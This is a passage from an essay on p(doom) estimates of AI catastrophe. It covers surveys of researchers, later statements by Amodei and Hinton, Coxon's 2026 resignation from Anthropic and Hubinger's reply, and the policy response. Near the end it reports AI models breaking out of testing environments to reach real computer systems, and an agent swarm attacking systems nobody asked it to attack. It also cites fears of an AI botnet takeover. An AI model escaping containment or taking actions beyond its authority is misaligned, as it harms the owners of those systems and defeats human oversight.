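The first person gives strong efforts only a 5 percent chance, and the second gives them 98 percent:

First person: 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

Second person: 0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

A newspaper would call the first a doomer and the second an optimist, but both believe that raising the chance of strong efforts by one percentage point would reduce the chance of doom by about 0.9 points (0.01 × (0.95 − 0.03) = 0.0092). They disagree about how likely people are to make those efforts, and so about how much work remains to raise that likelihood.

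The strongest support for Roose's concession that p(doom) works like a Rorschach test is that people's estimates rest on different assumptions. According to a note in PauseAI's list, the 60 percent chance of avoiding doom given by its founder, Joep Meindertsma, consists largely of "we can pause". AI Impacts' list includes an estimate by the researcher Rohin Shah that assumes no extra safety work by people concerned with the long-term future, so it should not be compared directly with Meindertsma's, which counts on an intervention.

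If Anyone Builds It also warns that listeners can misread these estimates. Some people have a high p(doom) because they think humanity can't prevent disaster, and others because they think it can but won't. If listeners assume the first when most speakers mean the second, they may give up on preventing an avoidable disaster. A low estimate can also mislead if the speaker assumes that governments will slow AI down in time, because listeners may conclude that there is no need to slow it down.

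One objection is that giving a single overall number does little harm, because one person's choices barely change the odds. This is reasonable for most people at a party, but much weaker for the head of an AI company or the head of a government agency, and Roose quoted both.

### Who gets asked, and what surveys find

Like most lists of p(doom) estimates, Roose's article featured prominent people. In one online discussion, the maker of a search tool covering 392 podcast episodes reported estimates from 10 to 99 percent and described 10 to 20 percent as among the lowest in serious circles. A reader replied that people who appear on AI safety podcasts, or who use the term p(doom), are likely to give higher estimates than others. The tool's maker agreed, adding that sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun rarely appear on those shows and tend to reject the question when they do. Roose's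 selection was less affected by this bias because it included Levie, and because Khan had come on Hard Fork to talk about competition policy.

Famous estimates can also influence other people's estimates. Suppose two people guessing the number of beans in a jar would independently say 1,000 and 5,000, which average 3,000. If the second person sees the first guess and lowers their own to 3,000, the average falls to 2,000 because the first guess has influenced both numbers. People who know what Hinton and Bengio said may adjust their p(doom) in the same way, so a long list of similar numbers can contain less independent judgement than it seems to.

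A survey can at least put the same question to a broad group. In October 2023, about two months before Roose's article, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One version of the question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. According to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 1,321 researchers answered it. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

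Another version of the question set a limit of 100 years. Its median was also 5 percent, and its mean was 14.4 percent. The two means are surprisingly close, given that one question covers a century and the other covers all of future time. Respondents may have thought that a disaster would happen within a century or not at all, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

Roose's figures look different depending on whether they are compared with researchers' median or mean estimate. Khan's 15 percent was close to the mean, which a minority of very high estimates pulled up. It was also three times the median, so more than half of the researchers were less worried than she was. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei were above the median too, and Shear's range started at the median. Most of the people Roose quoted were therefore more pessimistic than a typical researcher, though well within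 the spread of the field.

Self-selection can move the answer much further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk answered a similar question. Before the event, the mean was 50.5 percent and the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, which may help explain the gap. Other possible reasons are that the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered bands to choose from, and that AI had advanced considerably in the two years since the researchers' survey.

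AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the method describes the results as "coming soon". In November 2026 Kauk still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark for an experiment that asked 241 language models the question without a time limit. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower spread than the researchers'. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities in 18 percent of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect published estimates and choices made in training, and that chatbots may be giving users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

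## What the people quoted have said since

Of the six people whose 2023 estimates appear above, only Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton have clearly given a p(doom) estimate since. Amodei has repeated his old range while objecting to the term, and Hinton has split his estimate into two. Emmett Shear continued to describe the danger without giving a figure, and there is no known newer estimate from Lina Khan, Yoshua Bengio or Aaron Levie. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who was not one of the six, gave the estimate that reached a mass audience in September 2026.

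### Amodei's 25 percent

In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom) on stage in Washington. "I really hate that term," Amodei replied. Axios reported that he then gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they would go "really, really well". The two numbers add up to 100, leaving no room for a moderately good or bad future, so he seems to have been dividing the possibilities roughly in two. Axios told readers that the question was about AI destroying humanity, a much narrower outcome than things going "really, really badly".

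The 25 percent Amodei gave in 2025 is probably the top of the 10 to 25 percent range he gave in 2023, rather than an increase. In 2023 he also put the chance of everything going fine at 75 to 90 percent, so his 2025 answer matches the gloomier end of both ranges. Axios noted that he was already on record with 25 percent. Emily Chang interviewed him in June 2026 for the Bloomberg programme The Circuit. According to the summary on a transcript site, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he "reaffirmed" a 10 to 25 percent chance of civilisational collapse. If the 2025 answer was a revision, he reversed it within nine months.

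"Reaffirmed" suggests that Chang put the range to Amodei and he accepted it, which is weaker evidence of fresh thinking than a number he volunteered. *Dario Amodei's full picture*, an account of the programme in the newsletter The AI Corner, quotes an exchange about refusing to board an aeroplane with a 25 percent chance of crashing. It prints the exchange as a single speech, but probably Chang made the comparison and Amodei replied, "25% is too high". Amodei added that the goal was to make the probability much lower.

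Amodei also told Chang that Anthropic's actions lower the risk more than they raise it. His range can't show whether he is right, because the claim compares the current risk with the risk if Anthropic didn't exist. For example, he would be right if the risk were 20 percent with the company and 23 percent without it, but both numbers fall within his range.

In January 2026, between those two interviews, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. He wrote that "our odds are good", which is compatible with a 75 to 90 percent chance of success, but he made that judgment conditional on people acting decisively and carefully. He also warned against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risk.

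The essay helps to explain why his estimate is well above zero but far below those of the best-known pessimists. They usually argue that an AI trained to achieve many different goals will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and so will seek power over people. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. He says models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from, and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. He still expects some of their odd behaviour to be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that it is in a video game and must defeat every other player. He concludes that misalignment is not inevitable "or even probable, from first principles", but is a real risk.

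The outcome Amodei is estimating has changed more than his number has. In 2023 it was a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by the model, misuse or conflict. The 2026 essay lists five kinds of danger, including mass unemployment and the destabilising effects of very rapid change. Someone could reasonably count either of these as things going "really, really badly" even if civilisation survived. If Amodei did so in 2025, his 25 percent covered more outcomes than the 25 percent of 2023, and the chance of collapse it included may have been smaller.

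### Hinton's two estimates

Hinton gave later figures in a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. His own impression was that the chance of catastrophe was above 50 percent, but he put it at 10 to 20 percent after taking other people's opinions into account.

The same person can honestly give both answers. Suppose a doctor examines a patient and thinks a serious illness is 60 percent likely, then learns that four equally good colleagues examined the same patient and found nothing. The doctor may still see no mistake in the original reasoning, but would be unwise to stay at 60 percent, because the colleagues may have noticed something the doctor missed. Forecasters call the original 60 percent an independent impression and the adjusted number an all-things-considered estimate.

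A simple way to model the adjustment is a weighted average, in which *w* is the weight a person gives to their own view:

all-things-considered estimate = *w* × own impression + (1 − *w*) × other people's estimate

Suppose Hinton's own impression was 50 percent, his adjusted estimate was 15 percent, and everyone else's estimate was 5 percent, which was the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Then *w*, the weight he gave his own view, is about 0.22 ((0.15 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05)). If he had the survey's mean in mind instead, which was about 14 to 16 percent depending on the question, he gave his own view almost no weight. Hinton may not have calculated anything, but either way he was deferring heavily to people who were less worried.

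Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent reflects what he believes. His impression of over 50 percent is the better figure to use when averaging the opinions of many experts, because the lower range already includes other people's opinions and an average would count them twice.

News reports generally print the lower range. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives it as a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades. The Conversation then asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. Axios repeated the range in September 2026 without a timeframe.

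Hinton's 2023 estimate of 10 percent assumed that AI goes unregulated. Later reports give a range of 10 to 20 percent without that condition. Removing the condition should lower his estimate, so the higher range suggests he has become more worried. But reporters may have omitted a condition that he still attached. Hinton also explicitly adjusted the new range for other people's views, and it is unclear whether he did so in 2023.

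### Shear, Khan and the others

On the Clearer Thinking podcast in June 2024, Shear still thought that self-improving AI could end the world. He gave no probability, and he thought AI was still quite far from being that dangerous. His 2023 range had no deadline, so expecting the danger later doesn't imply a lower p(doom). Shear founded the AI company Softmax in 2025, and no new range from him has surfaced since.

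Khan has kept speaking in public, including in a conversation with the economist Paul Krugman in July 2026, but the only p(doom) figure attributed to her is still the 15 percent she gave on Hard Fork three years ago.

The latest figure in circulation for Bengio, 20 percent, is also from July 2023. Its age matters more in his case because he gave some of his reasoning, including a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade. If the whole risk depended on human-level AI arriving by then, his estimate implies a 40 percent chance of catastrophe once it existed (0.20 / 0.50). Someone who kept that 40 percent but, after watching AI since 2023, now thought human-level AI 90 percent likely by the same date would put the overall risk at 36 percent (0.9 × 0.4). Bengio may have changed his mind about either part. Anyone who lists 20 percent as his current view assumes that he changed neither,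 or that the changes cancelled out.

The passing of three years by itself changes an estimate much less. Someone who estimated a 10 percent risk in 2023, spread evenly over the thirty years to 2053, would have about 9 percent left at the end of 2026. Any large change must come from what people have learned about AI since.

No later figure has surfaced from Levie or from Ajeya Cotra.

The online encyclopedia gives figures for the two Hard Fork hosts, 5 to 15 percent for Roose and 5 percent for Newton, but doesn't say when they made these estimates or what outcome and time horizon they cover. It is unclear, then, whether Roose already held that view when he wrote the article. If he did, he was less worried than most of the people he quoted.

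### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage when a model learns from an enormous amount of text. In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

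If Coxon is right about that, executives give journalists lower estimates than the ones they believe. His account carries some weight because he worked among them, but outsiders can't check private conversations. Amodei had at least said 25 percent in public.

Coxon's argument was narrower than many summaries suggested. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure on it, not that it was fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He didn't think private companies should make such a decision alone.

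Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at over 10 percent within the next decade, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

Hubinger's time horizon differed from Coxon's. "The end of the decade" was a little over four years away, while "the next decade" runs to 2036. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Many researchers would expect the risk to grow as AI improves, which would make the early share smaller.

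Hubinger's figure also looks closer to Hinton's 10 percent from 2023 than it is. Hinton was describing thirty years without regulation, which works out to about 0.35 percent a year. Hubinger said "over" 10 percent in ten years, and even 10 percent would be about 1.05 percent a year, about three times Hinton's rate.

Some readers suspected a publicity stunt, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon had denied this in the post, and he then told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. That is a good defense of Coxon, but it doesn't cover Hubinger, who still worked there. Still, telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its most important future product would probably not help the listing.

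### The public reaction in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 a journalist could introduce p(doom) to readers as a curiosity from Silicon Valley, but by 2026 much of this was familiar. Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 on which more senior people had given a similar warning, and concluded that this one differed mainly in its reach and the political mood. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to another Fortune (2026) article, whose writer sounded weary of "another doomsday AI post" that left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

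Axios published an explainer, Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), as ABC News had done three years earlier. In *P(doom)* (2026), the software developer Armin Ronacher describes reading about Hubinger's estimate that week, looking up p(doom) in an online encyclopedia and finding Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent, which came from a 2023 podcast. He was more worried about what AI would do to people outside the industry than about someone using it to build a nuclear weapon.

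The speaker's position also affected how people reacted to the number. Hinton, Khan and Shear had spoken from outside the AI companies. Hubinger was responsible for safety research at a company building the technology, and he was staying. In an essay titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that alarming claims from a former employee were nothing new, and that the replies from people still at Anthropic were more shocking. Although a forecast is not a threat, Newport's reading is understandable when the forecaster's employer is helping to create the danger.

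Recent events had also made the danger easier to picture than in 2023, when nobody quoted in the article could point to anything comparable. PBS noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

The political response was also quicker. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for senators the following week. Axios wrote that the greater political risk was that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres. Polling partly supports this. The Pew Research Center found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and the share stayed about the same in 2024 and 2025, so public unease began years before Coxon's post.

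Within days of the post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons, neither of which was Coxon's resignation. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

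This was a large change of policy for someone whose p(doom) had apparently stayed the same. Amodei explained that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. The case for delay depends on how much the extra time would lower the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in both years, but a year's delay starting in 2023 would cut it to 19 percent, while one starting in 2026 would cut it to 12 percent. A person could reject the delay in 2023 and support it in 2026 without changing their estimate.

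Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, whereas no halt had followed the 2023 open letter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei did, however, include governments in his plan. He also asked companies to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its competitors.

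In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He wrote that people could make it very small with the right choices. Cotra had made a similar point in Roose's article.
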